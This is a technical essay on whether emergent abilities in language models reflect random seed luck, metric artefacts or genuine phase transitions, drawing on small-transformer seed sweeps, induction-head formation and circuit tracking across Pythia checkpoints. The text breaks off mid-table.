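OpenAI trained GPT-3 once at each size, and no rescoring of those models can tell us how a second 13-billion-parameter model would have done. Repeating the training hundreds of times is affordable only for small networks. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained several thousand small transformers and found that a jump on a graph of score against size can come from the luck of individual training runs. (The 2026 version of their paper has the title *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.)

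### Two hundred networks of each size

Zhao and colleagues measured length generalization, the ability to solve longer problems than any in the training data. In their main experiment, networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. This is hard for transformers, so the researchers had them write the answer backwards, from the units up, and gave each digit a label marking its place. For 34 + 28, the network writes 2 and then 6. Each network's score was the share of 64,000 test sums it got entirely right.

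They trained 200 networks at each size, differing only in the seed. To separate the effects of width and depth, they varied the number of attention heads per layer from 1 to 12 in six-layer transformers, and the number of layers from 1 to 12 in transformers with eight heads per layer. In a second task, networks counted upwards from one number to another. These networks trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60, with 250 seeds per size.

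On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues plotted accuracy against size separately for each seed. Seed 93 had the highest emergence score, the measure Schaeffer and colleagues used on BIG-Bench, because its accuracy jumped between two neighbouring sizes. Seed 205 had the most linear curve. Both seeds used the same data, training recipe and scoring rule, so a lab that had run only one of them would have reported either an emergent ability or steady progress, depending on the seed.

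The two curves are the most extreme of 250. The same seed, such as seed 93, gives networks of different sizes unrelated starting weights, so each curve is a series of independent draws, one from the results at each size.

### How a gradual change produces a jump

At many sizes, the 200 accuracies on the addition task fell into two clusters, one very low and one very high. If a share π of the runs succeeds, with average accuracy a, and the rest fail, with average accuracy b, then the mean over all runs is

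mean = πa + (1 − π)b.

Suppose that successful runs average 90% and failed runs 2%, and that a larger network raises the probability of success from 0.4 to 0.6:

| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Mean accuracy | 37% | 55% |
| Most common result | about 2% | about 90% |

The mean rises by 18 points, but the most common result rises by 88, because success has gone from slightly less likely than failure to slightly more likely. If a researcher trains one network of each size, there is a 36% chance that the smaller one fails and the larger one succeeds, which looks like a breakthrough. There is a 48% chance that both results fall in the same cluster and performance seems not to change. In the remaining 16% of cases, the larger network looks far worse.

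Ten seeds per size would not help much, because the difference between the two observed success rates would have a standard error of about 0.22, which is larger than the difference itself. Using 200 seeds per size would reduce the error to about 0.05.

The measured results look like this example. As the networks grew, the most common accuracy on 40-digit sums jumped at one size, while the mean rose more smoothly. Zhao and colleagues then counted a run as successful if it scored above 20%. Both the share of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs increased gradually, except between two and three layers.

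The probability of success may change gradually because a larger network has more chances of a lucky start. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) trained about 200,000 networks on a puzzle in which a few of many on-off switches control a light, and the network has to work out which ones. They recorded how often training succeeded at each combination of width and amount of data, and found that wider networks succeeded more often. They explain this as a parallel search: every neuron starts with random connections, a few happen to start near the right switches, and a wider network is more likely to contain one of these. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest the same for attention heads, after finding that extra heads lowered the final loss on two artificial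 tasks.

In the simplest version of this idea, each of r neurons is lucky with probability q, independently of the others, and one lucky neuron is enough. The probability of success is then

P = 1 − (1 − q)^r ≈ 1 − exp(−qr),

which is smooth in r. Going from a 10% to a 90% chance of success takes about 22 times as many neurons.

On the counting task, however, the share of successful runs fell as networks got wider over a range of intermediate widths, then recovered. The successful runs kept improving throughout, so the dip in average accuracy came entirely from more frequent failure. If widening a network adds searchers, it shouldn't make failure more frequent, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain why it did here.

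### Whether exact matching made the clusters

All-or-nothing scoring can make a single population of networks look like two groups, just as it can make gradual improvement look abrupt. If the networks' per-digit error rates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100% to 0.01%, with no clusters, a quarter of the networks would score below 2% on a 40-digit answer and another quarter would score above 96%. A histogram of their scores would have a peak at each end.

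Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a continuous score. For each test problem, they took the probability that the network gave to each correct token and kept the lowest one:

score = average over test problems of min_i p(correct token i).

They also used the corresponding loss, the highest for any token in the sequence. Averaging over the tokens would have hidden the failures, because a network that fails on a long sum usually gets nearly all the digits right. The worst token reveals the error, and its probability still rises continuously as the network improves.

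Both clusters also appeared in worst-token probability and worst-token loss, and they were most distinct at the same sizes as in accuracy. The evidence is stronger for addition than for counting, where the failing runs formed only a broad bump on the long tail of the loss distribution. Even at the size where the counting networks split most clearly, only a quarter of them failed.

### Language models and grammar

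To look for clusters in a real language model, Zhao and colleagues used the half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They replaced the weights of its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, then trained the whole network further on mixtures of English news and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The share of MMLU questions ranged from 5% to more than 20%, and they repeated the experiment with 80 different reinitializations for each mixture.

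With 10% MMLU data, the loss on MMLU fell into separate clusters. With 5%, the loss showed clusters among the weaker runs that accuracy did not, so the continuous metric made the results look less smooth. The distribution of ordinary training loss across 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, which suggests that the clusters are specific to the multiple-choice skill. A 1.5-billion-parameter version also produced clusters, but from only 20 runs per mixture.

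A histogram of 80 runs can look lumpy by chance, so they applied the dip test, which *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) introduced to check whether a sample has more than one peak. The test plots the fraction of runs that score below each value and finds the single-peaked distribution whose plot is closest. The dip is the largest gap between the two plots. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the runs share one score and half share another. For the MMLU loss at 10%, the test rejected a single peak with p < 0.001.

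Rejection in the dip test means the distribution has at least two peaks, but it doesn't show what caused them. The test is also weak when one cluster is small. If 5% of runs succeed and the rest all fail in the same way, the dip is only 0.025, which sampling noise can easily hide with 80 runs.

A larger limitation of the Qwen experiment is that all 80 runs inherited the same pretrained weights in all but the last layers. They shared nearly everything the model had learned about language and the exam subjects, and differed in how they relearned to use it. Zhao and colleagues attribute the sudden improvements on MMLU to learning the answer format. Full pretraining from different seeds might produce more variation or less, and it might not produce clusters. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark scores varied greatly across eight complete pretraining runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter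 model, even when the order of the data was fixed. This makes it plausible that luck affects scores at this scale, but eight runs are too few to tell two clusters from one wide spread.

The grammar experiment in the revised paper avoids this problem because it trained small language models from scratch, with 80 seeds per setting. The models had to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training questions fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary, and a wrong rule, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Only the test sentences distinguished the two. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it every time. The three-layer models' scores formed a single peak around 70%.

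When Zhao and colleagues varied the share of training sentences that favour the correct rule, average accuracy across seeds jumped from near 0% to 80% once that share reached 10%. The probability of success therefore changed sharply in this experiment. It changes gradually only for some tasks and some ways of scaling, so researchers have to measure it in each case.

### What is left of the two positions

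The addition experiment somewhat weakens both sides of the dispute over emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that small models lack and large models have, but some networks in the experiment had the skill at sizes where most lacked it, and some still lacked it at the largest size. The size at which one series of runs jumps is therefore a poor estimate of the size a skill requires.

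Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover this task either, because individual networks still fall into two separate clusters when the score is continuous. Only the average over seeds is smooth, and hardly any network scores near that average. A company that trains one expensive model will get a result from one cluster or the other, and even with a perfectly smooth curve of success probability, it would know only the odds in advance.

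### The smallest network that can succeed

The probability of success mostly changed gradually, but Zhao and colleagues found one abrupt change in the distribution. At the smallest sizes, every addition network failed on 40-digit sums. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two heads per layer, well before success became the most common result. They interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the task.

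To measure the change, they used the Wasserstein distance between the results at each size and those at the largest size. This distance is the root-mean-square difference in accuracy after ranking the runs at each size and pairing those of equal rank. It dropped sharply at the threshold. The formula doesn't create that drop, because an early drop requires a large change in the runs. If every run scored either 0 or 1 and 90% succeeded at the largest size, a rise in the success rate from 0% to 30% would lower the distance by only 0.17, while a rise from 60% to 90% would lower it by 0.55.

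The location of the threshold is less clear. The main text puts it at three layers, but an appendix lists the two-layer networks among those with the most distinct clusters. And 200 failures in a row don't show that success is impossible. A network with a 1% chance of success would fail 200 times in a row 13% of the time, and the streak rules out only probabilities above about 1.5% with 95% confidence. A steep rise in the success rate from 1% would therefore look like a new ability appearing where there had been none.

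Layers and heads also come only in whole numbers, so the experiment can't distinguish a jump from a steep slope. The best evidence for a hard minimum comes from the counting task. Single-layer networks, however wide, scored almost perfectly on sequences of the training length but all failed on longer ones. Perhaps one layer can't carry out the necessary steps in order. That would be a real threshold, but not a phase transition like freezing.

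### Whether two clusters are two phases

A split between failing and succeeding networks near a threshold isn't enough to show that they are two phases, even though two competing states are the usual mark of a first-order transition. *Phase transitions in the frustrated Ising model on the square lattice* (Jin, Sen and colleagues, 2012) discusses a magnet with competing forces between its spins. An earlier study had classed the magnet's transition as first-order over a wide range of settings because the energy histogram had two peaks. In part of that range the transition is continuous, and at one setting the double peak vanished only on grids about 2,000 spins wide (four million spins). To indicate a first-order transition, the valley between the peaks has to keep deepening as the system grows, which, according to *Phase transitions in a lattice population model*, doesn't happen at a continuous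 transition.

A trained network stays where its run ended, whereas a magnet in equilibrium divides its time between its two states according to their free energies. The size of each cluster of runs therefore depends on how often random starting weights lead there, which may be unrelated to which solution is better.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, draw a similar distinction. In Bayesian statistics, one assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, given n training examples. A group of similar solutions then has a free energy of roughly

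F = nL + λ log n + constant,

where L is the loss of the best solution in the group and λ measures its complexity. As n grows, the probability can switch from a simple group with a high loss to a complex one with a low loss. This transition has a precise definition, with the amount of data in the role that size plays in physics. Sudden changes in ordinary training have no such definition, and Chen and colleagues offer only a hypothesis that a Bayesian transition lies behind them.

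The range of sizes over which both clusters appear also counts against equilibrium coexistence. At a first-order transition, the odds between two states near the threshold x_c are about exp[kN(x − x_c)], where N is the system size and k is a constant. The odds go from 1:9 to 9:1 within a window of width 4.4/(kN), so in a large system both states appear together only in a narrow range around the threshold. The addition networks had two clusters from two heads per layer up to the largest width, a sixfold range. The failing networks might still be stuck in the wrong state because nothing has triggered the change, like water that stays liquid below 0 °C. Training them for much longer would test this.

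The decisive experiment would vary the length of the addition task as well as the size of the network, which was the only one of the two that Zhao and colleagues varied. It would repeat the study with, say, 20, 40, 80 and 160 digits, lengthening the training problems in proportion to the test problems, and measure the range of widths over which the success rate rises from 10% to 90% at each length. In a first-order transition, that range would shrink relative to the threshold width as the task grew. If success depends on independent lucky neurons, a harder task lowers q, the chance that any one neuron is lucky. The curve then shifts to larger widths, but the width at 90% success stays 22 times the width at 10%. That result would indicate a crossover, even if the runs at each length split cleanly into two groups.

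The height of the susceptibility peak would be nearly useless as evidence here, although it is often the most convenient evidence in physics. The susceptibility is the variance multiplied by N. When half the runs succeed and the clusters are a distance d apart, the variance is at least d²/4, so the peak grows in proportion to N even if chance alone decides which seeds succeed. *Macro-level reinforcement tunes the transition order of reversible social contagion* (2026), which models the spread of behaviour through a network of people, finds a peak that grows roughly in proportion to the number of people, as expected at a first-order transition. It also finds that the two levels of activity stay apart as the population grows and that the threshold approaches its final position as 1/N, which is stronger evidence.

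Continuous transitions, like first-order ones, can produce two clusters. A magnet that cools through its continuous transition ends up magnetized either up or down, so a histogram over many magnets splits from one central peak into two. The grammar models have one peak at 70% with three layers and two peaks, at 0% and 100%, with six. They look more like the magnets than like the addition networks, where a second cluster appeared far from the first. Two depths aren't enough to tell, but testing the depths in between could show whether the peaks move apart gradually or are fully separated as soon as they appear. In grokking, where Bi and colleagues did enlarge the task, the seeds formed a single peak even close to the threshold.

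## Induction heads: a sudden change during training

The experiments on arithmetic and addition compared trained networks of different sizes. Researchers have also reported jumps within a single training run. The best-known one involves a circuit that language models use to continue repeated patterns. Researchers know how this circuit works, so they can measure it directly instead of inferring it from a test score.

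### The circuit and its score

An induction head is an attention head that raises the probability of token [B] after a sequence [A][B] … [A]. For example, if a story mentions "Mrs Dursley", the head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. It does this whatever the tokens A and B are, so it doesn't depend on a memorized table of word pairs.

The circuit needs two heads in different layers, so an ordinary one-layer network can't implement it. An attention head computes a "query" from the current token and a "key" from each earlier token, and it takes information from the positions where the two match best. In the first layer, the key at B's position depends on B alone, so no head there can select B because it came after A. A previous-token head solves this by copying information about each token into the position after it, so B's position now also contains the information that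 A came before it. In a later layer, the induction head attends to the position whose preceding token matches the current token, A, and copies B to the output.

To measure the matching step, researchers write out a random sequence of n tokens twice and record where each head attends during the second copy:

score = (1/n) × Σ (attention from position i to position i − n + 1), summed over i = n + 1, …, 2n.

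In the sequence 7 3 9 7 3 9, for example, the head at the second 7 should attend to the first 3. A head that always puts all its attention on the correct token has a prefix-matching score of 1. With n = 50, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014. The tokens are random so that ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help. The score averages attention weights without applying a threshold, so a half-formed head gets an intermediate score.

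### The reported phase change

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic followed these heads through the training of 34 transformers. They compared the heads with the models' in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion it was roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

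Prefix-matching scores rose abruptly in the same window. The training loss had a bump there, the only place where its curve wasn't convex. These changes appeared in every model with more than one layer, but not in one-layer models. The final in-context learning gain of 0.4 nats was about the same for a tiny two-layer network and one with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change and tentatively compared it to melting ice.

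The choice of tokens 50 and 500 doesn't seem to matter. Before the change, the loss stopped improving after about the 50th token of a passage, but after the change it kept improving well beyond that. Since both measures are continuous, the scoring rule probably didn't cause the jump.

The spacing of the measurements is a more serious concern for the large models. Olsson and colleagues saved these only when the number of training steps had doubled, so for most of them the snapshots nearest the window came at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. The whole window is about as wide as one gap between snapshots, so a steady rise over two billion tokens would look the same as an instant jump. The small models, with one to six layers, are much better evidence. They changed at 1 to 3 billion tokens and were saved about every 50 million tokens, which puts about 40 snapshots within that range. The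 rise in these models is fast but has a measurable duration.

Researchers still claim sharp transitions based on widely spaced checkpoints. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked another kind of head in the public language model OLMo 1B, one that attends mostly to the first token of the text. The share of such heads rose from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints 147 billion tokens apart, which Xu calls a sharp phase transition. Checkpoints this far apart can't show whether the share jumped or rose gradually between them.

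### Whether the heads cause the improvement

Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to build. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1),

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns. The key at B's position can now contain information about A without help from another layer. If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models should now acquire it, and they did. Two-layer models acquired it earlier than before.

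The team also removed attention heads one at a time from trained small models. In models made only of attention layers, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. The result was less clear for small models that also have the usual layers of neurons between the attention layers, and the team did not run the test on large models. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported an independent check. Making a previous-token head always attend to the previous token, instead of computing its own attention, reversed 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head.

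Olsson and colleagues name several reasons for caution. With only 15 points in time, a coincidence between two changes in a large model is weak evidence. The models may be learning to combine layers in general at this stage, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. And a constant 0.4 nats could hide later changes in the mechanism. Xu's results make this last concern more concrete. In three models with about a billion active parameters, only about a third of the heads that were induction heads at formation or at the end of training were induction heads at both times.

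All the models trained on a given dataset also received the same text in the same order, so an unusually repetitive stretch could have made them change together. Small models trained only on books changed in the same way, which counts against this explanation. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) provides more direct evidence by tracing which training samples most influenced the heads. It finds these samples spread evenly over training, with no cluster at the jump. The heads kept developing even with 95% of the samples in the critical window masked. The jump seems to need no special trigger in the data.

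### Predicting when the heads form

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is specific to Anthropic's training setup. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained networks of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size B (the number of passages processed before each weight update) and the context size C (the number of tokens per passage). They also analysed six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a public family of language models.

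They dated the change by taking the highest prefix-matching score of any head at each checkpoint and fitting three joined straight lines to the curve, for a flat start, a rise and a plateau. The first joint is the "emergence point". This is a sensible way to assign a date, but the joint isn't evidence of a kink in the curve, because the same fit to the smooth logistic curve from the first section would also have a joint near x = 0.8.

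A regression on 35 models gave the number of updates before emergence as T/(B^0.37 C^0.62), with T = e^13.26, or about 574,000. Each update processes B × C tokens, so the number of tokens is

N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

Doubling the batch size therefore reduces the number of updates by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. For Pythia's settings, B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens, regardless of model size.

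Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula on four-fifths of the models and tested it on the rest, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variance in the logarithm of the number of updates. The timing was also similar across three random seeds. For six combinations of batch and context size, the standard deviation was at most about 16% of the number of updates. In the addition task, by contrast, the seed often determined whether a network succeeded at all.

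Adding model size to the regression made no significant difference (p = 0.966), but size could still have an effect. The models range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, a factor of 140 (about two orders of magnitude, not the three the paper counts). The 95% confidence interval for the size exponent runs from −0.130 to 0.125, so emergence could come almost twice as early or almost twice as late in the largest model as in the smallest. Pythia's early checkpoints are also spaced by doublings, which limits how precisely anyone can date the change in the largest models.

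The formula's accuracy also seems to depend on parts of the training recipe that it leaves out. Anthropic's small models had a context of 8,192 tokens and processed about a million tokens per update, which implies a batch size of 128. The formula then predicts emergence at about 370 million tokens, but the change came at 1 to 3 billion. Part of the gap may come from extrapolation, since the longest context in the fit was 2,048 tokens. Another likely reason is that Anthropic raised the learning rate (the size of each weight update) gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens. The formula's prediction is further off for OLMo 1B. That model processes about as many tokens per update as Pythia, yet Xu finds no induction circuit at the 10-billion-token checkpoint and first finds one at 23 billion. Xu dates a circuit by when its heads pass a high threshold, which happens after the rise begins, but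 this delay seems unlikely to account for a factor of more than ten.

### Shifting, slanting and the choice of metric

Aoyama and colleagues distinguish two ways a training setting can change the curve. "Shifting" moves the emergence point, and "slanting" changes the slope of the rise that follows. Batch size only shifts the curve. Context size does both. With longer passages, the heads form after fewer updates and the rise is steeper. The heads never form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. The researchers suspected that longer passages steepen the rise because they contain more repeated word pairs. To test this, they held context size fixed and changed the share of passages with repetitions. This slanted the curve without significantly shifting it.

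They compared four metrics on the same network: the prefix-matching score, how much a head's output favours the correct token, how often the whole model ranks that token first (its accuracy), and the token's average rank. All four changed abruptly at about the same time, but accuracy changed a little later than the others. A model that moves the correct token from rank 50,257 to rank 2 has made nearly all the possible progress without gaining any accuracy. With a batch size of 512, the model seems to fail when judged by accuracy, but the average rank improves suddenly. Here the all-or-nothing metric delays or hides a jump that the more gradual metrics show, whereas in the GPT-3 experiments it created one.

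Training time isn't the only possible control parameter. In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 networks on artificial text in which they controlled two properties: how often a token recurs within a passage (frequency), and how often the recurring token has the same successor as before (reliability). Heads formed when both were high enough. The fitted boundary, where the best head reaches a score of 0.5, is

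reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

If 10% of tokens are recurrences, the boundary is at a reliability of about 37%. The fitted curve is logistic, and at fixed frequency the score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as reliability increases by a factor of 2.3. This is a useful measurement of the range over which the score changes, but all 60 networks had the same size and context length, so it is the single S-shaped curve that Bi and colleagues criticize.

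### Why gradual learning can look sudden

Simpler tasks show what happens during the flat stretch before the jump. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from random Markov chains, in which each token's probabilities depend only on the token before it. Every sequence came from a different chain, so the network had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. It first gave every token equal probability, then used the frequency of each token so far, and after a long plateau switched quickly to counting which token follows which. One-layer networks never made the last step. When the researchers chose chains in which single-token frequencies carried no information, learning was faster and the long plateau disappeared, so learning to use those frequencies probably delays learning which token follows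 which. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that this setup assumes unlimited data, so the amount of data could not be used as a control parameter.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied the sudden change by holding parts of the circuit in their trained state while the rest learned. Their two-layer transformers had to label a handwritten character by finding a matching example earlier in the sequence. The researchers identified three subcircuits, which pass on information about the previous token, find the match and copy the label. When the other two were already in place, the copying part improved smoothly and the matching part improved more or less smoothly. When all three learned together, the loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly. Adding more classes of character delayed the drop by slowing the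 matching part, and adding more labels delayed it by slowing the copying part. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an even smaller model, whose training reduces to 19 effective parameters. Three of them form the induction head, and training only those three reproduces the sudden change.

Singh and colleagues explain the effect with a toy model in which the output is a product of three learned quantities. If these are single numbers a, b and c and the target is 1, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and gradient descent changes a at the rate

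da/dt = bc(1 − abc),

with matching equations for b and c. While b and c are small, a barely moves, and the same holds for the other two. Solving the equations gives these times:

| Starting point | abc reaches 0.1 | abc reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| a = b = c = 0.01 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| a = b = c = 0.1 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| a = 0.01, with b and c fixed at 1 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

The rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about two units of time in every row. Compared with learning one part alone, learning three parts together adds a long wait before the rise but doesn't make the rise faster. The rise looks like a jump next to that wait. The model has only three numbers, so none of these rises can be a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

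### Whether the window narrows

In a larger network, the same interaction between parts might still produce a real transition. Testing this would require comparing the width of the rise across network sizes, which none of these studies does. Olsson and colleagues saved too few snapshots of their large models to measure a width. Edelman and colleagues and Singh and colleagues did not vary network size in their main experiments, although Singh's team found that training with one second-layer head instead of eight delayed the drop. Aoyama and colleagues come closest, since their three-line fit gives a slope for every run, but they compare slopes across batch sizes, context sizes and rates of repetition, not across network sizes.

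The point in training at which induction heads emerge hardly changes with model size, but this doesn't show that their emergence is a phase transition. In both the random graph and the logistic curve, the change stays in one place as the system grows, but only the random graph has a transition.

The steeper slopes at longer contexts aren't enough to show a phase transition either, because a longer context also makes the emergence point earlier. If a curve keeps its shape but is compressed into half the time, its slope doubles. For the rise to narrow relative to its location, the slope would have to grow faster than C^0.62, assuming the final score stays about the same. Aoyama and colleagues report that the slope increases with context size, but not how fast.

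The missing experiment is feasible at small scale. A team could train networks of, say, 10, 40, 160 and 640 million parameters with the same data, batch size and context size, use dozens of seeds for each, and save a checkpoint every few updates around the predicted emergence point. For each run, they would divide the time the best head takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final score by the time at which it reaches 50%. A ratio that kept falling towards zero as the networks grew would be evidence of a transition. They would also have to control the size of the starting weights, because wider networks usually start with smaller individual weights. In the toy model, reducing the starting values from 0.1 to 0.01 narrows the relative window about tenfold, even though the number of parameters stays the same.

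## Circuits across the Pythia models

The Pythia models already meet several of these requirements. The research group EleutherAI built them for outsiders to study how language models of different sizes learn. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same English text in the same order. Each model trained for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens (1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens), or 300 billion tokens in total. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints of each run, at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step.

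Researchers can look for the same circuit in Pythia models of several sizes at the same training checkpoints. Whether they can also tell how abruptly the circuit forms depends on when those checkpoints were saved.

### The same circuits at every size

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) follows four simple skills through training. The best known is indirect object identification. Given "When Ann and Tom left the shop, Tom gave a coin to", the model should predict "Ann", the name that appears once, rather than "Tom". The other three are choosing a pronoun that fits a name, completing a date range with a year later than its start, and matching a verb to its subject. The paper scores each skill by the difference between the right and wrong answers in probability or in logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities).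 These scores are continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have created the jumps.

To find the circuit for a task, Tigges and colleagues paired each prompt with a corrupted twin, for example with the two names swapped so that the right answer changed. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and layers of neurons. For every connection, they used gradients to estimate how much the model's score would drop if that connection carried the twin's signal instead. They then looked for the smallest set of connections with large estimated effects, up to 5% of all connections, that kept at least 80% of the model's score when the rest carried the twin's signal. They repeated this at every checkpoint, for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

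The models learned each task after a similar number of tokens, whatever their size. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models. "Name-mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on the name task. On the name task, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million.

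Individual heads continued to gain and lose roles after that. One head in the 160-million-parameter model became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, while the model's score stayed up. The algorithm persisted through such changes. Tigges and colleagues divided the name circuit into three steps: detecting the repeated name, signalling which name to avoid, and writing the answer. They measured how much of each step the known types of head accounted for. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for writing the answer, with no dramatic shift in any model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But they took these measurements only at checkpoints where every type of head was already present, so the results are good evidence that the algorithm persists once it exists but can't show whether it formed suddenly.

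Any of several shared training conditions could explain why circuits form at similar times in different Pythia models. According to the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, the point in training at which induction heads form depends on batch size and context size, which are the same for every Pythia model. The models also share a learning-rate schedule, in which the rate rises until roughly step 2,000, and are trained on the same text at each step.

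### One checkpoint in the window

Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in their own models. In Pythia that window runs from step 1,192 to step 2,384, and it contains a single checkpoint, at step 2,000. The period in which name movers appear contains three. Later in training, the checkpoints are much closer together relative to the time elapsed:

| Checkpoint | Tokens so far | Next checkpoint | Extra training before it |
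|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.54 billion | 512 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 2,000 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 8.4 billion | 5,000 | 25% |
| 20,000 | 42 billion | 21,000 | 5% |
| 65,000 | 136 billion | 66,000 | 1.5% |

This spacing is the main obstacle to testing for a phase transition. Suppose a circuit goes from 10% to 90% of its final strength over 800 steps in the smallest model and over 8 steps in the largest, with the midpoint at step 1,500 in both. In both models, the circuit is weak at step 1,000 and strong at step 2,000. The rise is a hundred times narrower in the largest model, as physicists would expect near a transition, but the published checkpoints would look much the same if it took 800 steps at every size.

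Several newer studies have the same problem. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) tracks every head in two Pythia models over 22 checkpoints and describes a sharp formation phase between 1 and 4 billion tokens. Only the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 fall in that range. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses 19 checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter model and notes that none exists between steps 256 and 512. The induction-head formula puts the start of the rise in that gap, at about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens.

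### Why the dates disagree

Aoyama and colleagues report that induction heads emerge in Pythia at about 0.8 billion training tokens, while Tigges and colleagues report that they emerge soon after 2 billion. Both results can be right because the two groups measured different things.

The formula gives the point where the score begins to rise, but a reader judging from a plotted curve will usually pick a later point, where the rise is obvious. The spacing of the checkpoints exaggerates the difference. Step 512 comes at 1.07 billion tokens and the next checkpoint at 2.1 billion, so a rise that mostly happens between them becomes visible only at about 2 billion.

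The two teams also scored different heads. Aoyama and colleagues tracked the highest-scoring head in the whole model. Tigges and colleagues summed the scores of all heads in the task's circuit and normalized the total across checkpoints. Suppose one head reaches a score of 0.5 at step 512, and seven more reach 0.5 by step 3,000. At step 512, the best-head curve is at its final level, while the summed curve is at an eighth of its maximum. The summed curve also omits any induction head that the circuit search doesn't select, and at step 512 the models can't yet do the tasks that define the circuits.

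### How measuring a circuit can create a jump

Exact-match scoring made GPT-3's progress look abrupt because it ignored partial success. A threshold for counting attention heads can likewise make gradual change inside a network look abrupt. In their analysis of the name circuit, Tigges and colleagues counted a head as a name mover only if it scored above 10% on a test of copying and removing it hurt the model. If a head's score rises from zero by one percentage point per checkpoint, the summed score of heads above the threshold stays at zero for ten checkpoints, jumps to 11, and then rises by one point per checkpoint. If several similar heads cross the threshold together, the jump is several times larger.

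Sums over a changing set of heads have a related flaw, because they can rise even if no head's score changes. If eight heads each score 0.4 at two consecutive checkpoints, but the circuit includes only two of them at the first and all eight at the second, the sum rises from 0.8 to 3.2.

That verdict is noisy. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) shows that one automatic search method returns substantially different circuits when it processes the heads within a layer in a different order, and that another is sensitive to which names appear in the prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites similar results from Méloux and colleagues for the method that Tigges and colleagues used. A researcher who compares two checkpoints could therefore see parts of the circuit replaced even when nothing important has changed between them.

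Tracking a fixed set of heads avoids this problem but can mislead if the set is chosen from the finished model. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) finds that the billion-parameter Pythia model learns subject-verb agreement early. The model first carries information about grammatical number mainly through a head in layer 15, and later through one in layer 13. Anyone who tracked only the layer-13 head would conclude that the agreement circuit emerged late. Scoring every head at every checkpoint and reporting the whole distribution would be safer.

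Normalizing each model's curve separately removes information that finite-size scaling needs. If the strongest total is 0.05 in one model and 0.9 in another, dividing each curve by its own maximum gives both a maximum of 1. In the scaling form, the order parameter at the threshold shrinks as N^(−β/ν), and no one can check this from the normalized curves.

The time axis can also create or hide a sudden rise. Consider a quantity that follows 1 − exp(−t/2,000), where t is the training step. It grows fastest at the very start and slows down steadily, with no waiting period:

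| Step | 64 | 256 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
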